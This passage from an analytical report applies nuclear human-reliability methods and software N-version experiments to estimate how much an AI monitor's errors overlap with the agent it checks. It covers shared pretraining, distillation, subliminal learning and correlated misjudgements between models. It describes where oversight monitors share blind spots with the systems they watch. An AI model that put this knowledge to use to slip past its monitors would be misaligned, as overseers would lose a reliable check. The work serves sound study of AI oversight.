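The inspectors did worst when defects were rare (1% of items or fewer), when they only observed, and when they had to look for many kinds of defect at once. The first condition is a concern when checking good work, because a performer who errs once in 100 tasks, as in the report's opening example, is reliable enough to make the checker less attentive.

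The estimates also cover only conditions that the checker can observe directly, without interpretation. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, add that most of the handbook's error rates concern actions that follow rules, and that relatively little information exists on errors of interpretation and decision-making. The tax return suggests that these errors are the most likely to survive a separate check, so the estimates provide the least information about the errors for which a user of the scale most needs it.

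### Do the estimates already include dependence?

If an analyst treats 0.10 as a basic miss rate and applies moderate dependence, the conditional miss rate is 0.229 and the credit factor falls from 10 to 4.4. This calculation counts the dependence twice if 0.10 is already a conditional rate.

Most of the evidence suggests that the checker's figure is a conditional rate rather than a basic miss rate, though Swain and Guttmann never say explicitly which it is. They explain that performer and checker are not independent, because a checker who considers the performer reliable expects correct work and may miss an error in plain view. They allow a lower figure of 0.05 when the performer is a novice, because the checker will watch a novice more carefully. A basic miss rate would not depend on who the performer was. In an example, they also calculate the rate of uncaught errors by multiplying the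 performer's error rate by the checker's figure without adjusting it.

They call 0.10 the "basic" figure, which suggests otherwise, because "basic" is also their word for the error rate of a task in isolation. Here, though, the word seems to mean only the value they start from before halving or doubling it.

The safer course is to use the estimates as they stand, without applying the equations to them.

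The estimates imply a good deal of independence if they are read as conditional rates. A routine check at 0.10 cannot be moderately dependent, because at that level even a checker who made no errors when working independently would miss one error in 7. A hands-on check at 0.01 cannot even have low dependence, for which the minimum miss rate is one in 20. This is hard to square with Swain and Guttmann's remarks about trust and their view that zero dependence between people is rare. Either the estimates for single checkers are optimistic or the scale is too severe for checks of this kind.

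### Checks that add nothing

All these estimates assume that the checker carries out the check. Swain and Guttmann describe an inspector at an assembly plant who did not. An assembler had to tighten a part to a specified torque, using a wrench with a built-in meter, while the inspector watched over his shoulder. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own instructions, read the meter and say whether he agreed with the assembler. Swain and Guttmann would expect him to catch nine errors in ten if he did all this.

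In practice, the assembler called over a friend to act as inspector. The friend asked what the torque was supposed to be, and the assembler told him and began to tighten, watching his friend instead of the meter. He stopped when the friend said it was right. The inspector relied on the assembler for the correct value, and the assembler relied on the inspector for the reading, so together they made only one set of observations. An analyst who gave the usual credit for a second person's check would underestimate the rate of uncaught errors by a factor of 10.

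In the independent version of this check, the inspector must find the correct value without the assembler's help. If the assembler tells him the value first, he can still notice a wrong reading on the meter, but not that the assembler has the wrong value in mind.

The frequency of such checks matters more than the frequency of skipped ones. Swain and Guttmann estimate that people fail to start a required check about once in 1,000 times, which hardly changes the result. But if one routine check in ten were as empty as the one in the assembly plant, the overall miss rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.19 and the credit factor would fall from 10 to about 5. Swain and Guttmann also estimate that people misuse checklists half of the time, for instance by ticking off several steps at once, and some reviewers of the draft thought that estimate too optimistic.

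Swain and Guttmann reject, for the kind of work they studied, the argument that checking does harm because a performer who expects a check becomes careless. With a miss rate of 0.10, the performer's error rate would have to rise more than tenfold before the check did more harm than good, and they knew of no such case. The argument is stronger for poor checks. At a miss rate of 0.5, a doubling of the performer's errors would cancel the benefit, and if the check catches nothing, any added carelessness is a net loss.

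### Several checkers in a row

Swain and Guttmann cite no study of repeated checking in nuclear plants. Their closest evidence is an experiment that Harris and Chaney reported in 1969, in which experienced inspectors at an electronics assembly plant examined the same products repeatedly. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the second and third each found about 15% more. Later inspections were much less effective, and after the sixth the inspectors found essentially nothing new.

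If the 15% refers to all the defects, then out of every 100, the first inspection missed 55 and the second found 15 of those, or 27%. An independent inspection of the same quality would have found 45% of them, or about 25. The inspectors' basic miss rate was 0.55 and the conditional rate at the second inspection was 0.73, so *a* is about 0.4, between moderate and high dependence. This is the dependence of one checker on another, not on the performer. It need not mean that one inspector influenced the next, because the first inspection removes the easy defects and leaves the harder ones.

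The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann expect less of people in a working plant, where a second or third checker does not expect to find anything and may regard the job as make-work. They therefore assume high dependence between successive checkers, with a miss rate of 0.5 for the second, and give no credit for a third or later checker on a routine task. Two successive routine checks then have a combined miss rate of 0.05 and a credit factor of 20. Giving no credit beyond the second checker removes most of the excess credit that the equations would give a long chain of highly dependent checkers.

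SPAR-H has a similar rule but sets different levels. As Whaley and colleagues quote it, dependence must be at least moderate for a second checker and at least high for a third or fourth. An analyst who has a compelling reason to choose a lower level may do so, but must write the reason down. Suppose that three checkers each have a basic miss rate of 0.1, that the first is independent of the performer, and that the other two are at the lowest levels the rule allows. The combined miss rate is

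0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55 = 0.0126

which gives a credit factor of about 80, four times the limit under THERP. The rule also sets no minimum for the first checker, whose independence contributes most of the credit.

By 2011 analysts were applying the rule to any human error that came third or fourth in an accident sequence, even if it had nothing to do with checking. Whaley and colleagues responded by limiting the rule to cases where the analyst is modelling a second or later checker as a means of recovering from an error, the checker is standing at the operator's shoulder, and the relationship between the two people gives a psychological reason for dependence. For example, the two might know and trust each other and not use a form. Whaley and colleagues cannot think of a case in the NRC's standard plant models in which one human failure event serves as a check on the one before it.

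The correction was necessary, but it leaves unclear how to grade a remote checker. Someone who reads the performer's log in another room is not beside the performer, so the minimum levels do not apply, but the shared log may still make the check highly dependent. An analyst should not assume the checker is independent just because the rule does not cover the case.

### Who has to justify what

The larger dispute is over what an analyst should assume without specific evidence. Whaley and colleagues describe THERP as a method for subtasks, such as pressing a button or turning a switch, where the analyst should assume dependence unless independence can be justified. SPAR-H deals with human failure events, each of which usually covers several tasks, such as recognising a leak and deciding what to do about it. Whaley and colleagues argue that these events are normally independent, so the analyst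 has to justify dependence before choosing a level for it.

Whaley and Kelly argue that separate events are dependent only if something connects them, usually a mistaken understanding that lasts from one event to the next. Misleading instruments or a situation that resembles a familiar one could cause such a misunderstanding. If the analyst finds no connection of this kind, the events are probably independent. They add that stress, time pressure and complexity usually do not justify a further adjustment for dependence, because SPAR-H already raises the error rate of each event to allow for them, and adjusting again would count them twice.

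Whaley and Kelly give an example from a pressurised-water reactor that was shut down. A relief valve opened and stayed open, and the coolant level fell by about 15 inches in the 17 minutes the operators took to isolate the leak. To assess how much worse the event could have been, the NRC considered a sequence in which the operators fail to recognise the leak and then also fail to inject water within the 70 minutes available. Whaley and Kelly put the dependence between these two failures at zero. They reason that by the time water was needed, the pumps would be running badly and alarms would be sounding, which would be enough to make the operators think again.

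A rating of zero dependence seems too confident here. In Whaley and Kelly's account, the operators may have missed the leak because they did not believe the instruments that showed the level falling. People who have explained away one set of readings might explain away another, as Whaley and Kelly's own theory allows. The choice between zero and low dependence matters a great deal because the two ratings give very different error probabilities when the basic error rate is small. Whaley and Kelly describe much of their guidance as new and not yet evaluated for use in risk models.

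The contrast with THERP is also less sharp than they make it. Swain and Guttmann usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure once the operator has begun following it. But they recommend low dependence rather than zero when the analyst has not studied the task in detail, to allow for unforeseen connections.

THERP and SPAR-H largely agree on how to treat a check on a single action. Whaley and colleagues explain that SPAR-H took its rule for successive checkers from THERP, where the rule applies to recovery within one event. Their presumption of independence does not extend to checks within an event, so anyone who claims that such a checker is independent of the performer has to show why. If the comparison with human checkers holds, the same applies to a developer whose monitor reviews an agent's actions one by one.

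*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes a later NRC model that has no fixed distances between levels. The analyst first looks for five relationships between two failures: shared functions or systems, shared location, shared personnel, shared procedures, and closeness in time. If any is present, and the failures are neither independent nor completely dependent, the analyst asks how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. It might create extra work, mislead the operators about the situation, or use up staff and equipment. In a detailed analysis, the analyst then recalculates the second error rate under the changed conditions, so the result includes an explanation of what raised it. A quicker screening method gives each remaining cause of dependence its own probability of producing the second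 failure, and the analyst combines these probabilities with the original error rate. With a single cause of probability d, the result is d + (1 − d)k, which is THERP's formula with d in place of a. The screening method keeps THERP's ceiling on credit, but the analyst has to name a cause for it.

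## Why separately built programs still fail on the same inputs

An analyst who follows THERP's guidelines looks for links between performer and checker, such as shared training, a shared log or a habit of trust. Software researchers found that programs can fail on the same inputs even when their programmers have no links to each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone to handle correctly.

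The discovery came from work on N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a voting program takes the majority answer. With three versions, two correct answers outvote a wrong one. Airbus used a pair of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used a pair for signalling around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again, now that language models can write them cheaply. Predictions of such systems' reliability usually assumed that separately written versions fail independently.

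### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions only by email to avoid accidental hints. Each student received 15 sample inputs and their correct outputs for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The tests were different for every program because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

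Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a version as failing on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 results wrong. The programs were good. Six never failed, the average version failed on about 700 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656.

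At these failure rates, if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once. The excess was 100.51 standard deviations. If failures were independent, it would exceed 2.33 in only 1 of 100 experiments, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

Programs written by students on opposite sides of the country still failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. As a checker of version 8, version 20 would have missed every error, which is complete dependence. Dependence was lower in the other direction, because version 8 failed on only about a third of the 936 inputs on which version 20 failed.

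Most pairs did much better. Knight and Leveson's counts contain 4,550 joint failures across 351 possible pairs, counting an input on which three versions failed as three joint failures. So when one version failed, a second version picked at random also failed about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.05% under independence. The degree of dependence, *a*, is therefore about 0.018, which is well below THERP's value for low dependence but still reduces the second version's average credit factor as a checker from about 1,900 to 54. These figures count every joint failure as a miss. The real credit for comparing two versions could be higher, because the comparison would reveal an error whenever they gave different wrong answers.

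Some versions failed on the same inputs because the students who wrote them shared a misunderstanding. The program had to detect whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student checked whether the angle they form is zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. But versions with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. This made each of their versions fail at least 71 times, but it caused joint failures on only eight inputs.

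### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had worked on N-version programming since the 1970s, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it was a casual classroom exercise and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much variety in solutions. In a later UCLA experiment with six programs, they had found very few identical faults.

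Knight and Leveson answered the criticism in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first publishing their results. They said the UCLA group had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, some of the faults that did this were in unrelated parts of the code and appeared to have nothing in common. They added that the 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for different solutions and made the programs more alike.

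The best evidence on the main charge is a replication by a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group ran a similar analysis on 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, came to the same conclusion as theirs. So a more disciplined process does not guarantee independence. The objection about scale is stronger, but it applies equally to the UCLA programs, which were also tiny by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they had set, and how much dependence to expect in larger programs remained open. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can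 justify assuming independence in the most critical systems, where the required failure rates are extremely low.

Using several versions still improved reliability, even though their failures were dependent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's versions were on average at least ten times more reliable than single versions. The average failure rate fell from about 700 in a million to about 40 in a million. If the versions had failed independently, it would have fallen to about one in a million. Some sets of three were still considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to any particular set.

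### How difficulty produces joint failure

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why developing programs separately is not enough to make them fail independently. They consider all the programs that programmers might write for a specification and define the difficulty of an input as the share of those programs that fail on it. For software that flies an aircraft, a landing in severe wind shear is a difficult input and level flight in perfect conditions is an easy one (Littlewood, 1996, *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*).

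Suppose that we pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On an input x with difficulty θ(x), each program fails with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a random input is therefore the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

probability that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

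This is Ghanem's formula for escaped flaws in the special case where builder and tester find the same tasks hard, so the covariance becomes a variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

For example, suppose that 10% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.91 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.01. The mean difficulty is

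0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1

and the probability that both programs fail is

0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.083

When one program has failed, the other fails with probability 0.083/0.1, or 0.83. The degree of dependence is (0.83 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.81. This is between THERP's high and complete levels, even though the two programs share nothing. If one program checked the other, the checker's credit factor would be 1.2 instead of 10.

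Combining Eckhardt and Lee's formula with the definition of *a* gives a direct link between difficulty and THERP's scale:

a = variance of difficulty / (mean × (1 − mean))

The denominator is the largest variance possible for a given mean, reached when each input makes either every program fail or none. In the example, the variance is 0.0729 and the maximum is 0.09. Smaller differences in difficulty have much less effect. If half the inputs had a difficulty of 0.05 and the other half 0.15, the mean would still be 0.1, but *a* would be only 0.03 and the credit factor would be 8.

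For very reliable programs, even a small *a* means that many more versions are needed. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty, so they assumed a pattern they considered reasonable, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest cause one program in ten to fail. A single program then fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs, and *a* is about 0.03. A majority vote needs 17 versions to get the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently. On inputs where more than half of all possible programs fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

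An analyst following THERP's guidelines would probably miss this source of dependence, because the guidelines don't cover how unevenly errors are spread across tasks. If two strangers at different universities worked from the same specification, the analyst would have little reason to choose more than low dependence.

Difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense depends on the programmers as well as the problem. If all the programmers had learned geometry from a textbook that omitted one case, inputs involving that case would count as difficult, and the formula would give the same result as if the geometry were inherently hard. Similarly, no measurement of how much language models' errors overlap can show by itself whether the overlap comes from the models or the problems. The cause doesn't change how much credit a checker deserves, but it matters for reducing the dependence, because better teaching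 can correct a gap in a textbook.

The model also describes averages over all pairs of programs that programmers might write. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating an input's difficulty would require running many separately written programs on it, which a new project does not have. The formula therefore gives a good reason to expect dependence, but it seldom gives the amount of dependence for a particular pair.

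### Choosing methods that fail on different inputs

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people write by deliberately different methods. A project manager might require each team to use a different programming language or a different way of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the probability that a program from method A and a program from method B both fail is

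mean difficulty under A × mean difficulty under B + covariance of the two difficulties

Two programs can fail together less often than independence predicts, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. THERP's scale has no level for this case. Suppose that method A has a difficulty of 0.19 on half the inputs and 0.01 on the other half, and that method B has the reverse. Each program fails on 10% of inputs overall, but the probability that both fail is 0.19 × 0.01, or 0.0019, on every input. The conditional miss rate is therefore 0.019, and the credit factor is about 53, compared with 10 under independence.

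Mixing methods also helps on average when the covariance is positive. The product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares, so the programs in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average for a pair built with method A and a pair built with method B. A mixed pair can still fail together more often than the better of those two pairs if one method is poor.

Using different methods helps only if they tend to fail on different inputs. A student who forgets that three points in a line can form an angle of 180 degrees would probably forget it in any programming language. A method that calculates the area of the triangle between the points would avoid the mistake, because the area is zero whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. So the more useful differences are those that affect how a program can go wrong, and finding them requires some idea of the likely faults.

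### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the problem of dependent failures by multiplying a different pair of probabilities. Their argument came from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

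Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. This differs from B's failure rate, since an imperfect channel might fail only once in a million demands.

The whole system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby make the very cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system's failure rate is then at most

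p_A × p_B

The multiplication is sound because whether B has a fault does not vary from one demand to the next. When A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail too. But B is no more likely to have a fault, because it either had one or did not before the demand arrived. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. As a checker on A, B would have a credit factor of at least 100, however much the demands varied in difficulty.

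All this assumes that p_A and p_B are known, but in practice an assessor has to estimate them. Testing can give good evidence for p_A. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 46,000 random demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. For p_B, the assessor has to judge how likely the channel is to contain a fault, using evidence such as the simplicity of the design, tests without failures and a formal proof that the channel meets its specification.

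The assessor's doubts about the two channels may also have a common source. Someone who suspects that the engineers misunderstood what the plant needs will have less confidence in both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a third number, C, for the probability of a shared fault that makes both channels certain to fail. The limit on the failure rate becomes approximately

C + p_A × p_B

With the values above, a C of 1 in 100,000 doubles the limit to 2 in 100,000. A C of 1 in 1,000 raises it to about 1 in 1,000, so the simple channel adds almost nothing to the case for safety.

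The choice of C is the weakest step, because it can decide the result and rests largely on judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider a value of about 1 in 100,000 reasonable, and they cite British nuclear guidance that recommends against claiming a lower figure for common-cause faults. But a limit on what a developer may claim is not evidence that the true probability is that low. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in many safety-critical systems, though they expect this to matter less for small backup systems whose requirements come directly from the safety case.

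Littlewood and Rushby's argument does not apply to a language model that monitors an agent, because nobody could plausibly claim that such a monitor is perfect. It could apply to a fixed rule that blocks every payment above a set amount, so that rule might be a useful part of a safety case. The argument would cover only payments above the limit, since even a perfect rule of this kind would let through a small payment to the wrong supplier.

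## Shared training and shared errors between different models

Knight and Leveson's students worked alone, some on opposite sides of the country, and their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. Language models usually have much more in common than those students did. Their developers draw on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base model, and use one model's output to train another. An analyst placing an AI monitor on THERP's scale has to find out which of these links it has to the agent and how much each matters.

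### Five ways to share a blind spot

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Models from competing companies will all tend to learn any mistake or convention that is common in that text. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science questions on which four models gave the same wrong answer, and finds that four of the six were genuine shared errors. In one case, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, the usual unit in chemistry, when the question's answer was in kilojoules per gram. A monitor with the same tendency would probably have accepted the answer.

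The THERP factor closest to shared training between models is similarity of training, which Swain and Guttmann treat as a reason to choose a higher level of dependence. But operators who took the same course had different schooling and jobs before it, which might help one notice the other's mistake, while a language model has only its training to draw on.

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers train further to make finished models. Two models with the same base share everything they learned up to that point. SPAR-H analysts record whether the same person or crew does both tasks, but neither "same" nor "different" fits these two models. They are more alike than any two colleagues, but their later training may have changed them in ways that matter for the check.

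In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the output of a teacher model. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tests how this affects errors in models that classify sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. The distilled students also made far fewer mistakes on background particles that the teacher classified correctly. These are not language models, but a language model trained to imitate a teacher's output is also trained to imitate its mistakes. Distillation could therefore improve a monitor's results on a general test, which lowers *k*, while making it a less independent check on its teacher.

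A monitor distilled from the model it checks is like a trainee who checks an instructor's work. Trainees are unreliable checkers partly because they hesitate to question their seniors, and a plant can encourage them to speak up. Encouragement would not help a distilled monitor, which makes the same judgement as its teacher without any deference. The link can also be hard to discover. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) calls distillation and training on model-written data a primary source of hidden dependence. If the agent and the monitor both learned from a third model, an analyst who compared only those two might see no connection.

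After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a model trained for the purpose, called a reward model, or a general language model that applies written rules. Two models trained with the same grader may have learned the same blind spots.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what passes from a grader to the model it trains. In 814 training runs with different graders, they trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A grader's mistakes about single answers mostly affected only those questions, but a pattern of rejecting answers to one kind of question spread to other questions of that kind. One strict grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, in a training set of 750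 questions. The trained model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, although it had never seen those questions in training. When Yue and Vance changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, refusals went from 5% to 90%.

Using graders from several companies did not prevent this, because the graders had the same doubts. When one of four graders rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. The blind spot in this experiment made the models too cautious, whereas a monitor's misses would come from a grader that is too lenient about some kind of action. Such leniency would probably spread in the same way, but this is an inference from the experiment.

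A shared grader resembles the shared procedures on Kichline and colleagues' list, or a supervisor who trained both workers. The resemblance is limited, because an analyst can read a plant's procedure and find the wrong step, whereas a model may learn something broader from its grader than the grader was meant to teach. The more strongly affected of Yue and Vance's two models refused even most of the capitals of former states that its own grader would have accepted.

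The fifth route arises only during the check. If the monitor relies on the agent's account of what it did, or works from the same ambiguous instruction, the two share evidence. This is the closest match to THERP, where a checker who relies on a log entry repeats any mistake in it. But a human checker can decide to go and look at the valve, while a monitor has only the information that the surrounding software passes to it, unless the developer has given it tools.

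A shared prompt can make models err together even when nothing else would. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a single model tends to get right or wrong together. He found none when he drew each answer independently, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared worked examples in the prompt or a random seed.

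This source of dependence is also the easiest to change. In Swain and Guttmann's tax return example, checking a column by adding it from bottom to top was less dependent on the first addition than adding it from top to bottom again. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tests a similar change with models that translate program descriptions into formal languages. On one benchmark, the rate at which two translations shared a wrong meaning was 25.2% when both used the same language and 21.9% when they used different languages. On another, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Many shared errors remained even with two languages, presumably because the model had misinterpreted the description before translating it.

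### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation usually passes on things that are visible in the teacher's output, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also acquire traits from output that seems unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats as its favorite animal more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

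The main condition for the effect is that the teacher and student have the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to the few places in the lists where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Leaving those places out of training removed most of the effect.

Later tests of the condition disagree somewhat. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the open models Qwen and OLMo. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, a million lists from a Qwen teacher that had been told to love cats. After training, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student built on Llama, another company's model, named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.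 The gap is very large, though each setting had only one training run. A different base model seems to reduce the transfer greatly without always eliminating it. The same paper cites a study in which traits passed between model families through ordinary text.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel even between models with the same base. They examined LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that precede each conversation. In one test, a student named wolves in about 50% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training, and in 13% when there were none.

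A fondness for wolves is a preference rather than an error, and none of these experiments measured whether a monitor misses more. They support the narrower point that a student can still take other things from its teacher after everything suspicious has been removed from the training data. THERP has no factor for this, since an apprentice who copied out an instructor's figures would not learn the instructor's favorite animal. An analyst undecided between two levels could reasonably choose the higher one when the monitor learned from the agent and they have the same base, but the experiments give no basis for a value of *a*.

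### How similar the mistakes of different models are

Counting how often two models agree would be a poor measure of shared mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

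CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over a set of multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues calculate it from the probabilities that each model gives to the options, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For accuracies p and q and m options per question, it is

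pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(m − 1)

If both models are right on 80% of questions with five options, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/4, or 0.65. If they actually agree on 79% of the questions, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often. Yang and Park's estimator of *a* has the same form, but with the conditional miss rate in place of observed agreement and *k* in place of chance agreement.

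Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether 39 other models had answered 8,707 hard questions correctly. Every judge tended to accept more answers from models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and acceptance. Much of this correlation arises because more accurate models give better answers and also resemble the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and generally lower for larger judges.

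One of their examples allows a rough estimate of miss rates. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If their written answers were about as accurate, then out of every 100 answers from each model, the judge must have accepted at least 30 of the 59 wrong ones from Qwen2.5-7B and at least 16 of the 49 from Llama-3.1-70B. The miss rates would then be at least 51% and 33%. Because both are minimums, the true gap could be larger or smaller.

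Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so differences in difficulty do not seem to explain the trend. Goel and colleagues warn that people may come to depend more on AI oversight as the models' errors become more alike. Their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions.

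*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. The data come from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. The last three rows of the table show how much each feature of a pair of models adds to the agreement.

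| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The figures for accuracy combine the effects that Kim and colleagues report separately for each model and for the pair. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company and architecture matters more than accuracy. On Helm, two accurate models from different companies agree more than two average models from the same company. A rule based only on lineage would therefore underestimate the dependence between leading models from rival developers.

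Public information about lineage may also be incomplete. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well the résumé and job description matched in each of 1,800 pairs. The models' ratings also tended to differ from human ratings in the same way, especially among accurate models, but whether models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

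### Tests with newer models

Most of the models in these two studies are now well behind the leading ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three stronger models from different companies, could pick the better of two responses. The three were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in one test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right on 66% of the same pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. This supports the trend that both earlier studies found.

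When two judges have the same error rate, the correlation between their errors equals *a*. A correlation of 0.56 is therefore slightly above THERP's high dependence. If both judges have an error rate of 8%, the second would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors, and its credit factor as a check on the first would be 1.7 instead of the 12.5 it would have if their errors were independent. This dependence is between two checkers, as it was for the factory inspectors in Harris and Chaney's experiment, for whom *a* was about 0.4.

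Hossain and colleagues found a much lower error correlation, 0.07, between a leading model and a small open one. Given the models' average accuracies, this implies that a small model repeats about 43% of a leading model's errors, while another leading model repeats about 50%. The small model would then be a slightly better check, even though it errs on a third of all pairs and a leading model errs on a ninth. This comparison rests on averages, however, and the small model would also dispute about a third of the leading model's correct choices.

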